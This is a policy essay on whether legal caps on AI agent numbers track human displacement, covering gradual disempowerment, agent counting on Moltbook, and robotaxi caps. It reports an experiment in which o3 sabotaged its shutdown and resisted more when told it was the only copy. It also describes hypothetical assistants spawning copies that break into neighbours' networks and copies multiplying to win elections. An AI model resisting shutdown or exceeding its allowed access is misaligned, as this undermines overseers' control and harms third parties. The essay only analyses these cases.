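# Do caps on the number of AI agents track the risk of human displacement?

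## What a cap on AI agents is meant to prevent, and how to test it

A cap on AI agents is a legal limit on how many AI agents may exist or run at the same time in a country, a market or a firm. Supporters want to prevent AI systems from displacing humans from paid work, reducing their share of income and excluding them from the decisions that govern their lives. Governments have long limited the numbers of other things, such as fishing boats and missiles, and officials in several cities are now debating caps on robotaxis, but caps on software agents are still mostly an idea. Their merit depends on whether the number of agents rises and falls with the harm. One reason to doubt this is that a single very capable agent may displace more people than thousands of weak ones.

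### Agents, instances and proxies

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. For example, a company might tell an agent to collect its unpaid invoices, and the agent would look up the debtors, write to them, answer their replies and record the payments. A chatbot that answers one question is not an agent. The definition in the Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) includes working for hours or days with minimal guidance.

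An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and memory. A developer can train a model once and then run thousands of instances of it. Counting agents mostly means counting instances. But as the law and economics professor Hadfield (2024) pointed out in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, software can run in two places at once or vanish and reappear, so the law would have to define what counts as one instance.

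A number cap, or quota, is a legal limit on how many agents or machines may exist or run. It regulates a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that lawmakers limit in place of the harm itself. For example, police cannot measure how badly a driver is about to steer, but they can measure alcohol in the breath. The law can rely on that reading because it tracks bad driving well enough and because drivers cannot easily get drunker without raising it. A number cap uses the number of agents as a proxy for displacement.

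### Three kinds of displacement

Displacement means people losing paid work, income share or decision-making power because AI systems take over their roles. These losses often occur together, but one can occur without the others.

The plainest loss is the loss of paid work, as when an employer buys an agent and lets a payroll clerk go. Losing income share is different. A clerk with a large pension fund may lose the job and stay comfortable, while another keeps the job at a wage that falls every year because the agent would do it for less. The third loss, of decisions, can happen to someone whose job and salary are safe. A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends keeps the job but no longer decides who gets a loan. The same can happen to a minister who signs what an AI system drafts, or to a reading public whose news and stories AI systems write and select.

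*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, bears on that last kind. It uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases in which relying on an AI system leaves a person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. The study also describes how this could affect the wider economy. If teams of people and AI systems outcompeted people working alone, and the teams' work departed from the values their human members would have expressed by themselves, important work would drift away from human values. Employment statistics would not show this, because people would still hold the jobs.

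### Erosion without a takeover

Much of the current worry about displacement goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argued that humanity could permanently lose control of its civilisation without any AI system seizing it and without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

They start by arguing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot run without people. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so a firm that ignored people both as workers and as customers would not last. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it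 can harm them.

Both kinds of steering weaken when people are no longer needed. A union has little leverage over an employer who can replace its members with AI. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-funded "rentier" states, which have tended to answer less to their citizens because they need less from them. Competition drives this process because a company that keeps humans in close control of every decision loses ground to one that delegates to AI. The same goes for armies and ministries.

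Kulveit and colleagues think that state support, such as taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens living on these payments would depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer depends on them. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich in absolute terms but lose relative influence, from a harsher one in which people cannot secure food, land or energy.

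All this rests on mechanisms and historical analogies, and its most contestable step is the one from "people no longer earn wages" to "people no longer have power". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, is the fullest attack on that step. It accepts that people would lose their wages, but argues that because humans own the capital, all income would flow to human owners if AI systems earned no wages. If AI systems did earn wages, cheap copying would push those wages down towards the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax the rest. On this argument, the result is a severe concentration of wealth and power among a few humans. The critic finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose power by competing with one another, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. The critic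 guesses that a world in which every human loses power, even though AI does what its makers intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what its makers intend.

Defenders of the paper answer that formal ownership is worth only what the state will enforce. In a world without wages, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who cannot earn back lost savings as a worker can. They cite the British Crown, in whose name officials still collect taxes, though the monarch has almost no say in how the money is spent. Others have pointed out that English kings gave up their powers after one was executed and another deposed, so the change was hardly gradual. The main question is whether formal ownership and office still give real control once no one needs the owner's labour or consent.

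Both camps expect most people to lose their wages if machines come to do nearly all the work. They disagree about whether a few owners or no human at all would then hold power. A cap on the number of agents does not determine who holds power, because a few owners could hold every permitted agent.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that in scenarios like this one, each loss of influence causes the next, and nobody organises, strikes, legislates or refuses. Real societies interpret new technologies and fight over them, and he expects major conflict before or during the spread of advanced AI. That seems right, but it shows only that the loss of influence is not automatic. A campaign to cap agents would be an example of the resistance he finds missing from these scenarios.

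### Why anyone would count agents

The case for counting AI agents starts with how easily they can be copied. A human expert takes years to train and can't be duplicated, whereas replicating an AI system takes only computing power, as Kulveit and colleagues stress. A firm can start another instance in seconds, and each copy works day and night without tiring.

A new copy of an AI agent may break no rule and injure nobody. It may do the same work as the previous copy, for a willing customer. Most law applies after the fact, when an injured person sues or a regulator fines a company for a breach. If the harm comes from many additions that are each harmless, there may never be a breach to act on. A cap avoids this problem by limiting the additions themselves. I think the nearest comparison is pollution, where one more car on the road hurts no identifiable person.

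The idea of capping the population of agents appears in an online forum discussion. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposed giving capable agents legal freedoms, such as owning property and making contracts, so that they would have less reason to deceive people. A commenter objected that rights would lead to large numbers of copies with rights, whose claims would shrink human wealth and power. Barnett replied that societies could in theory keep resources sufficient by "setting a cap on the number of entities (whether human or AI)", but he preferred to let property rights and rising prices discourage new copies. He also noted that humans have the same problem more slowly, since growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies a population by more than 10<sup>43</sup> in ten thousand years.

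The commenter, not Barnett, wanted the cap, and wanted it tighter for AI than for people, arguing that whoever makes an agent gets the benefit while future society bears most of the downsides. They also disagreed about what people stand to lose. Barnett expected people already alive to grow richer in absolute terms while their share of the world shrank. The commenter replied that people want autonomy as well as comfort. They were discussing agents that have rights and own property. Today's agents belong to firms and their customers, so a cap now would in practice restrict those owners.

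Others who expected AI agents to become this numerous proposed registering them instead of capping them. Hadfield, citing Mark Zuckerberg's forecast that there will be more AI agents than people, proposed that every agent doing business online have a registered identity and a person or company answerable for it. The Center for AI Policy, which lists human disempowerment and job loss as separate risks, called for registration of advanced agents, human approval of high-stakes actions and yearly federal reports on displacement.

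### What lawmakers have proposed

No legislature appears to have enacted a cap on software agents or to be considering one, though this is hard to prove and the bills are moving quickly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a mid-September overview, covers US federal proposals for audits of large developers, a way to shut down advanced systems, and a ban on "superintelligence". As WLRN describes them, none of these proposals limits how many agents anyone may run.

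Two of the federal proposals specifically address AI agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on how organisations find the agents on their networks, verify who built them and monitor what they do. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes the bill as a set of security standards for companies, and *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (IANS, 2026) adds that the standards would cover shutting down dangerous agents.

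Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a consumer protection measure. The draft would set up a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents and require agents to act in their users' interest, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) dates the formal introduction to July 2026. The registry might also produce a partial count of agents, because the draft defines its "custodial user agents" as software that a user authorises to deal with a large online platform (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). That definition excludes an agent that a company runs inside its own accounts department, where it might replace a clerk.

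The bill that most directly addresses displacement does not count agents. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reported a plan to tax AI developers and spend the money on jobs in housing, child care and elder care. According to Representative Greg Casar, the tax rate would rise with unemployment. The tax would therefore track something close to displacement itself, but it would also respond to unemployment that AI did not cause.

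### A formula for displaced work

Some simple arithmetic shows what a count of agents captures and what it misses. Let D be the number of worker-equivalents displaced, a worker-equivalent being the amount of work one full-time person would do in the same period. Then

D = N × h × r × f / 40

N is the number of agents and h is the hours each runs per week, so N × h is the total agent-hours per week. Multiplying by r, an agent's speed relative to a person, gives the hours a person would have needed for the same work. The factor f is the fraction of that output that replaces human work rather than adding work nobody would have paid a person to do. Dividing by 40, the hours in a full-time week, converts the result to full-time workers.

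Two invented fleets show how far the count can mislead:

| | Agents (N) | Hours per week (h) | Speed (r) | Fraction replacing people (f) | Workers displaced (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many weak agents | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Few strong agents | 10 | 168 | 20 | 0.5 | 420 |

The small fleet has a hundredth as many agents but displaces more than four times as many people, because each strong agent displaces 42 workers and each weak one displaces a tenth of a worker.

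A cap on N therefore bounds D only if h × r × f is also bounded. A week has 168 hours, which limits h, and f cannot exceed 1, so D can reach 4.2 × N × r. Speed, r, has no such limit. With ten agents at twenty times human speed, the worst case is 840 workers. With the same ten agents at two hundred times human speed, it is 8,400.

The formula is crude in three important ways. It treats f as fixed, although f depends on the market. If agents make legal letters cheap, people may order far more of them, and the lawyers may stay busy. It also assumes that ten copies of an agent do ten times the work of one, which is false when they duplicate each other's effort. Finally, it counts only work, not who receives the income from the agents.

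The formula's largest gap is that it doesn't account for authority. If a bank gives one agent the final decision on every loan, and the agent works 40 hours a week at ten times human speed and replaces human work entirely, the formula gives ten displaced loan officers. It gives the same number if the agent does the same amount of work preparing files for a person to decide, even though applicants at the first bank no longer have a human judge. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues formally that a single agent, pursuing human welfare and facing no competitor, can rationally arrive at the state that Kulveit and colleagues feared, in which people keep formal authority but lose actual control. This result is about a model, and it is an open question whether real systems would behave that way. If they sometimes do, a cap of one agent would not be low enough.

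### Five tests

Alternatives to capping the number of AI agents include limits on computing power (the chips and processing that train and run AI models), on the share of the economy that goes to AI systems or their owners, and on decision authority (the power to decide a matter without human approval). The same five questions apply to each.

1. Does the quantity move with the harm? When regulators push it down, displacement should fall, and displacement should not climb while the quantity stands still. In the invented example the count ranks the two fleets in the wrong order.

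2. Can anyone measure it? Inspectors need a definition that two of them would apply alike, and access to the records. Hadfield complained in 2024 that only the companies building agents knew how near a world full of them was, and that the law let them keep this to themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The number of agents is not on their list, though the measures that are would be difficult to collect too.

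3. How do people evade it? Kulveit and colleagues observe that the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get round it. Under a number cap some of the cheapest dodges are legal, such as running the permitted agents all night or merging two agents' jobs into one faster agent. Firms can also move the work to a country without a cap.

4. Does it stay valid as AI improves? If agents double in speed and nothing else changes, legislators must halve the cap to hold displacement where it was. To keep D at 100 with the strong agents of the example, they would have to allow two.

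5. What does the limit cost? Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI influence will often mean giving up something valuable, and their critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, holding that it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions from AI systems that would make them better. A number cap also has a cost of its own, because it is blind to f: an agent that keeps a nurse's records so that she can spend longer with patients uses up the same slot as an agent that replaces a clerk.

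## Moltbook's 1.5 million agents: what counts as one agent

The displacement formula starts with the number of agents. That number was given for the two invented fleets, but a regulator would have to determine it. Defensible counts can differ widely, as they do for Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026.

### How a forum reached 1.5 million

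Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. Members post, comment on posts and vote for the ones they like. Only AI agents may join, though people can watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an assistant with access to its user's files and messaging apps. The user sets up an agent, gives it a few personality traits and tells it to join. From then on it runs every four hours or more, reads the forum and decides whether to post.

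Moltbook reported over 1.5 million registered agents by 1 February, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. Four days later it showed more than 1.6 million, according to Huamani (2026) in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a paper from the same month, gives a figure of over two million and describes a society without human participants.

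The cloud security firm Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a short loop of code. The site had marketed all 1.5 million as autonomous, Roytburg (2026) noted in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, but it had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person running a script.

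Gal Nagli, one of the Wiz researchers, had tried the loop himself. According to eWeek, he wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, while Huamani gives the figure as one million. If the lower figure is right and the site was still counting those accounts, they made up a third of the 1.5 million agents. Leaving them out would cut the average from 88 agents per owner to about 59.

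Most of the agents also did very little. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports just over 124,000 posts from the claimed 1.5 million agents. Even if each post came from a different agent, about eleven in twelve agents had never posted, though some may have commented or voted.

### Who was doing the posting

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to work out which accounts ran on their own. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person who tells an agent to post right now makes the intervals less even. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by their mean. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Gaps of one, one and ten hours also average four hours, but they score above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent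 and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

The data covered 22,020 agents and their 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments. Only 7,807 of the agents had posted at least three times, the minimum needed for a score. Of these, 36.8 per cent looked human-directed, 26.5 per cent looked autonomous, and 36.7 per cent fell in between. These are shares of accounts, not of posts. "Human-directed" means that a person seems to have prompted the agent, whether or not that person wrote the words.

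The method is clever but rough, since a score based on three posts uses only two gaps between posts. Li checked it against other signs of human meddling. Among the most regular posters, 18.3 per cent belonged to owners whose Twitter accounts had no followers, compared with 28.5 per cent among the most erratic. The difference is in the expected direction, but the statistical link is weak. Li also used a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours back, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, against 36.9 per cent overall. Li took this to mean that the human-run accounts returned first. But a 44-hour gap can by itself make an account's timing look irregular, so the shutdown may have produced part of the difference.

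The evidence on comments is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4 per cent of the total, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that a single person ran all four accounts with a script.

A regulator counting Moltbook's agents could defend a figure of 1.5 million (registered accounts), 22,020 (accounts recorded as writers in Li's data) or 2,069 (accounts that wrote at regular intervals). The largest figure is more than 700 times the smallest. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that there was "definitely no definition for an authentic AI". None of the three figures is much use for estimating displacement, because hardly anyone had been paying people to write such posts.

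### One assistant and seventeen copies

Moltbook could have fixed some of this with ordinary precautions, such as a limit on sign-ups. But even perfect records would not show an inspector where one agent ends and the next begins. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, sets out that problem in detail and opens with a story set in 2030.

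In one hypothetical case, a householder lets their phone's assistant, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a network service that runs on an OpenAI model. A cluster of cheap agents built on Qwen, an open-source Chinese model, probes the routers nearby, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home network has been connecting through the neighbours' access points, one of which belongs to a defence contractor. A Claude instance appears in the logs, but nobody claims it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

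The number of AI agents that took part depends on what counts as one agent. The Claudes might be one agent because they began as identical copies, or eighteen because they had separate tasks and memories. They also worked so closely with the other systems that the whole collection might be one agent. Defining an instance as one running copy gives eighteen Claudes, but only by stipulation, and it does not help anyone work out which of them to blame.

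Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that might matter in law. "Thin" identity connects each action of an AI system to a responsible human, much as banks must know who is behind an account. It doesn't require counting agents, because once investigators know whose assistant broke into the contractor's network, that person's liability is the same whether the assistant was running as one copy or eighteen.

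"Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents by their goals, so that the law can penalise the agent that did wrong. This matters because owners cannot watch everything their agents do. Similarly, if a shop worker commits a murder, the law punishes the worker and doesn't only hold the shop liable.

Under thick identity, the number of agents depends on what they want. The article illustrates this with the twins Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two people. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving, and the law has to punish them together, as if they were one person. Eighteen copies of an assistant could be in either position.

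It is hard to tell whether copies share the same goals, because nobody can read an AI system's goals directly and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different ends. The article cites an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that they were the only copy and would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to their copies. It is equally possible that the added sentence made the shutdown sound more serious, regardless of how the models regard their copies.

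Thick identity is probably closest to what supporters of a cap mean by "one agent", since they worry about separate actors competing with people. It would also be the hardest way for an inspector to count agents.

### Algorithmic corporations

The article avoids counting agents by proposing a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would list its human owners and the digital keys that prove an action is its own.

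Whichever AI system holds the master key can act for the A-corp and hand out narrower permissions. In the slow internet story, one copy might get permission to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to 100 dollars. A bank would check the permission against the register without asking whether two copies are the same agent. The authors think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to do so through an A-corp, and businesses to check.

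The register would provide thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. An AI system needs money and computing power to do anything, and under this scheme the A-corp owns both. If a manager gives broad permissions to a copy with different goals, that copy will spend the money on something else. A-corps that make this mistake often will go broke, and the survivors will be those whose parts work toward the same goals and so behave like a single agent. This is a prediction from economic theory about companies that don't exist yet, and it assumes that courts will catch enough wrongdoing for the loss of assets to matter.

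If governments set up such a register, they would at last have something easy to count. But a cap on A-corps would limit very little, because one A-corp can contain any number of AI systems. The paper considers the opposite worry, that AI systems would register a new A-corp for every copy, and replies that fees and capital requirements would discourage this. It adds that AT&T has not split into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. A cap would give firms a further reason to put everything they run into a single A-corp.

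Arbel and colleagues also answer the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth until AI systems controlled much of the economy and people had lost their influence. They argue that without A-corps, there is a good chance the gains from automation will go to the few companies that own the technology. A state could tax A-corps and pay the money to people who lost their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less damage than taxes on human work, since AI systems may have no clear sense of leisure and so no reason to work less. People would keep political influence through the vote, and could bar AI from critical sectors or license A-corps so that only those with a trustworthy record may grow large.

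The tax proposal is a fair answer on income. The answer on politics is weaker because it assumes that voters will keep control of a state that no longer needs their work, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The licence would limit the size of each A-corp but not the number of A-corps.

### One system, six counts

Whether a firm complies with a cap can depend on how the law defines an agent. Suppose an insurer uses AI agents to settle claims. The system runs on two models, a large one that plans and a small one that writes letters. At busy times it runs 600 instances at once, four to a claim, so it works on 150 claims at a time. The instances use 120 accounts to access the computers of garages, hospitals and banks. The insurer has three installations of the system, for motor, home and travel insurance, which together do the work of 300 human claims handlers. Parliament then passes a law that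 no firm may have more than 100 agents.

| What counts as one agent | Count | Effect of a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | None, however many instances the insurer runs |
| Running instance | 600 | The insurer must shut down 500 |
| Account | 120 | The insurer closes 20 accounts and shares the rest |
| Deployment | 3 | None |
| Owner | 1 | None |
| Shared goal | 1 or 150 | None if the goal is to settle claims cheaply; if each claim is its own goal, the insurer must work on 50 fewer at a time |

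The system displaces 300 people in every row, yet the same cap can shut down most of it or none of it.

Moltbook's 1.5 million is a count of accounts. Accounts are the easiest unit to count because other companies' computers keep the records, but several instances can take turns using one login. Counting by owner makes no sense for a single firm. Across a whole market, a cap of 100 owners would let 100 firms run as many agents as they liked and shut everyone else out. Arbel and colleagues compare the difficulty of counting by model to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces every plank during the voyage. If the developer adjusts a model every month, an inspector must decide when it has become a different model.

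The last row shows why counting by goal would end up in court. The insurer's lawyers would say that all 600 instances share one goal, and the regulator's would say that they have 150. Both descriptions are accurate, so no fact about the software settles the dispute.

### Merging and splitting

Counting instances is the only definition under which the insurer clearly has to shut down most of its system, at least at first. Its engineers could then find ways to do the same work with fewer instances. Suppose each instance works about 40 hours a week and spends the rest waiting for a customer or a garage to reply. The engineers can have it work on another claim while it waits. If each instance can work 160 hours a week this way, 150 can do the work of 600. Chips that run them twice as fast would reduce the number to 75.

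The insurer is now 25 agents under the legal cap, and by the displacement formula it still replaces 300 people. Faster chips cost more, and an instance that handles many claims at once may mix them up. But the engineers didn't have to invent anything, and the cap gave them an incentive to build agents that each displace as many people as possible.

A firm can also do the opposite and split its operations. If the cap is 100 agents per company, the insurer can set up six companies with 100 agents each. If the law covers only agents that work for hours with little guidance, which is how the Center for AI Policy describes them, the insurer can cut each claim into five-minute steps. A new instance handles each step, reading the notes the last one left and then shutting down. No instance works long enough to count as an agent under the law, but the insurer still processes the same claims.

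When instances are short-lived, the count also depends on when the inspector takes it. A firm might run 50 at a time but start 10,000 in a day. A cap on the number running at once would allow this, while a cap on the number started each day would penalize the firm for shutting down idle instances and starting new ones later.

Legislators could prevent some of the splitting by counting a controlling agent and all its subagents as one unit, but then the insurer's whole system might count as one agent and the cap would no longer constrain it. A definition that prevents splitting tends to reward merging, and vice versa. Ownership rules that treat linked companies as one firm would help with the six subsidiaries, and regulators already have experience with such rules. But these rules wouldn't address the engineers' reduction from 600 instances to 75.

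### Where copies gain power by number alone

The argument so far assumes that an agent's effect depends on how much work it does. Some institutions instead give each member equal influence, and there the case for counting agents is strong. In an election, for example, each voter gets one vote. If copies of an AI system could vote, a weak copy would count as much as a brilliant one, and making the copies faster would not give them more votes.

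Suppose a town of 20,000 voters gave the vote to AI agents, and one agent and its copies doubled in number every hour. After fifteen hours there would be 32,768 of them, enough for a majority. Nobody would have lost a job, and the agents would need to exist only on polling day. In this case, the number of agents measures the loss of human decision-making power almost exactly, and would still do so as AI improved.

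Software has no vote in public elections, but a lot of everyday influence is already counted by account, as in online polls, petitions, product reviews and Moltbook's own voting. Wiz published the record of one Moltbook agent with 18 followers and a "karma", the site's reputation score, of 502,223. The record doesn't show where the score came from, but it is hard to see how genuine readers would have given such a high score to an agent with so few followers.

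*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, argues that AI systems might come to have far stronger moral claims to resources and influence than people do. This could happen through mass production, because very many minds might each benefit a great deal from a small amount of resources. It could also happen with a single mind that had a higher moral status than a human or could benefit much more. The paper warns that ignoring these claims could be a moral catastrophe and that honouring them naively could be a disaster for humanity. A cap on the number of copies would limit mass production but would not address the claims of a single such mind.

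An institution that counts individuals can protect itself by limiting either how many copies of an agent may exist or what each copy is entitled to. The town could rule, for example, that an agent and all its copies share one vote, so that each of 32,768 copies holds 1/32,768 of a vote. Copying would then give the agent no extra voting power, and the town wouldn't need to restrict it.

Limiting entitlements is usually easier to enforce than capping copies. A cap has to hold wherever there is a computer, including in countries that never agreed to it, and it also stops copies that do useful work and never vote. An entitlement needs checking only when someone claims it. Officials would still have to know which copies belong together, which brings back the problem of thick identity, but they can avoid this by giving the vote to the human owner. On Moltbook, one vote per owner would have cut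 the electorate from 1.5 million to about 17,000 and given Nagli's half a million accounts a single vote. Some people would respond by inventing owners, as the Twitter accounts without followers suggest, but electoral rolls and banks already have ways to check that a person is real.

The case for limiting copies is stronger if AI systems have moral claims of their own. Two copies that have spent a year doing different work and forming different memories resemble human twins, who each get their own vote. Making the copies split one entitlement might wrong each of them. A limit on copying avoids that wrong because the extra copies never exist. It would also protect state payments made per person, such as a basic income.

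Neither a cap on accounts nor a single vote per operator limits influence that comes from posting volume. Four accounts wrote a third of Moltbook's comments. A cap of 100 accounts would have allowed all four, and giving their operator a single vote would not have removed any of their comments. To restrain them, Moltbook would have had to limit how often an account may post.

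## Robotaxi caps in Portland, Washington and London

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an AI system, with nobody at the wheel. Robotaxis are much easier to count than Moltbook accounts because each one has a number plate and can be in only one place at a time. Officials can therefore cap them without first settling what counts as one agent.

Portland, Oregon, and Washington, D.C., considered caps on robotaxis in 2026, and London's mayor called for one. Officials in the two American cities wanted to protect drivers' jobs but also worried about traffic, parking and safety.

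### Portland

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told Portland officials in the autumn of 2025 that it wanted to operate there. City Councilor Mitch Green opposed the plan, mostly because he feared that robotaxis would make life harder for Uber and Lyft drivers, according to BikePortland's *A showdown looms over robotaxis on Portland streets* (2026). The city's transport officials had broader concerns, including jobs, congestion, urban sprawl and access to the cars' video recordings, according to BikePortland's *Robotaxis will need to jump through these hoops* (2026). They also expected benefits, such as safer streets and a new way to travel for people who can't drive.

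By July the council's public works committee was debating caps on fleet size and whether Portland wanted robotaxis at all (Pickar, 2026, *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*). In October the city's transport bureau proposed a limit of 75 robotaxis per company and 225 citywide during the first year, according to a local news report quoted by Townhall (2026), a conservative site hostile to the plan. Before selling rides, a company would also have to drive 50,000 test miles in Portland, half of them without a human driver in the car.

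If the only limit were 75 robotaxis per company, the total could grow with every new company, just as the insurer in the previous section could run 100 agents in each of six subsidiaries. The citywide limit prevents this, and it also means that three companies with full fleets would leave no room for a fourth. Both limits apply to the first year, so they would slow the arrival of robotaxis but not determine how many Portland eventually has.

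Portland's caps were still a proposal in mid-October, and state law may make them irrelevant for now. Axios reported that Oregon still requires a human operator behind the wheel in most cases, and that a bill to let Waymo operate in the state died in committee. That bill would also have stopped cities from banning robotaxis or imposing requirements on them alone, which could well have ruled out Portland's caps.

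### Washington

Washington currently lets companies test self-driving cars only with a person inside. On 1 May 2026 Charles Allen, a member of the Council of the District of Columbia, introduced a bill to let the cars carry paying passengers with no one else in the car. The *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* would have limited each company to 200 cars until the transport department approved its plan for a larger service. The department would then have set a new limit.

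Allen warns in the covering letter that robotaxis could displace taxi, rideshare and delivery workers. To be released from the cap, a company would have needed a plan explaining where its cars would park, how it would avoid driving them empty and how it would serve all eight of the city's wards fairly. None of these requirements concerned workers. The cap was mainly a way to make companies operate their cars responsibly.

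Under the bill, companies would have paid a tax of 15 cents per mile, on top of $6 million in fees for a three-year permit. After administrative costs, half of the money would have gone to public transport and half to training for rideshare drivers whose jobs were at risk. The department would also have had to publish a report on lost jobs within 180 days of the law taking effect. That deadline would probably have passed before any company could sell a ride, since the bill did not let services open until January 2028.

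The cap of 200 cars had little support at the July hearing. The companies thought it too low, and the D.C. Chamber of Commerce supported robotaxis but wanted the cap removed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, asked the council to raise it to at least 600 cars in its *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act*. Jaime Contreras, a leader of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, called robotaxis "a job killer", according to WTOP's *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026). Although the cap might have protected drivers, they and the unions mostly opposed the whole bill, as Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* (2026) describes.

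Allen published a stricter version in November. According to *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026), it kept the limit of 200 per company, added a citywide limit of 800 and required a new law to raise either. It would also have given rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively. In return, it would have halved the companies' tax to 7.5 cents per mile and removed most of their fees.

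On 12 November the transport committee split 3–3, so the bill failed. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* reports that Councilmember Zachary Parker voted against it because of its effects on existing jobs. He also objected that it allowed vehicles with up to ten passengers, which transport unions feared would take riders from their buses. FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* quotes Janeese Lewis George, the mayor-elect, as saying that the city should not be "a guinea pig". The opponents said they would like to see robotaxis in Washington eventually. For now the city has neither a robotaxi service nor a cap.

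In August, Nevada's transport regulator gave Tesla, Uber and Waymo permits for up to 8,000 robotaxis between them in the county around Las Vegas (Herger, 2026, *8,000 Robotaxis Permitted in Nevada*). That is ten times the total that Washington's committee found too risky.

### London

London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, called for a cap on robotaxis in autumn 2026. British law may give him some leverage even if Parliament never passes a cap. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a driverless taxi service needs a permit from the national government, which must first get the local licensing authority's consent. In London that authority is Transport for London, which the mayor chairs.

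### How many drivers one car can replace

A cap on software agents is unreliable mainly because r in the displacement formula, an agent's speed relative to a person, has no limit. A robotaxi, however, drives in the same traffic and under the same speed limit as a human driver, so r stays close to 1. Better software may make the car safer or smoother, but it will not make trips ten times as fast.

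The car's hours have a ceiling too, and Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and maintenance keep perhaps a third or more of a fleet off the road at any time. This leaves each car about 112 of the week's 168 hours, or the working time of 2.8 full-time drivers. Multiplying by the size of each fleet gives a worst case for each cap:

| | Robotaxis allowed | Full-time drivers displaced, worst case |
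|---|---|---|
| Portland, per company | 75 | 210 |
| Portland, whole city, first year | 225 | 630 |
| Washington, per company | 200 | 560 |
| Washington, whole city | 800 | 2,240 |
| Las Vegas area, all permits | 8,000 | 22,400 |

The real figures would be lower. The worst case assumes that every car on the road always has a passenger, but few people want a taxi at four in the morning. It also sets f to 1, meaning that a human driver would otherwise have made every trip, but some passengers would be new. At the Washington hearing, a man with autism told the council that robotaxis would help people like him who can't drive. Waymo said its local staff would grow from dozens to hundreds, which would offset some of the 560 driving jobs at stake with a fleet of 200.

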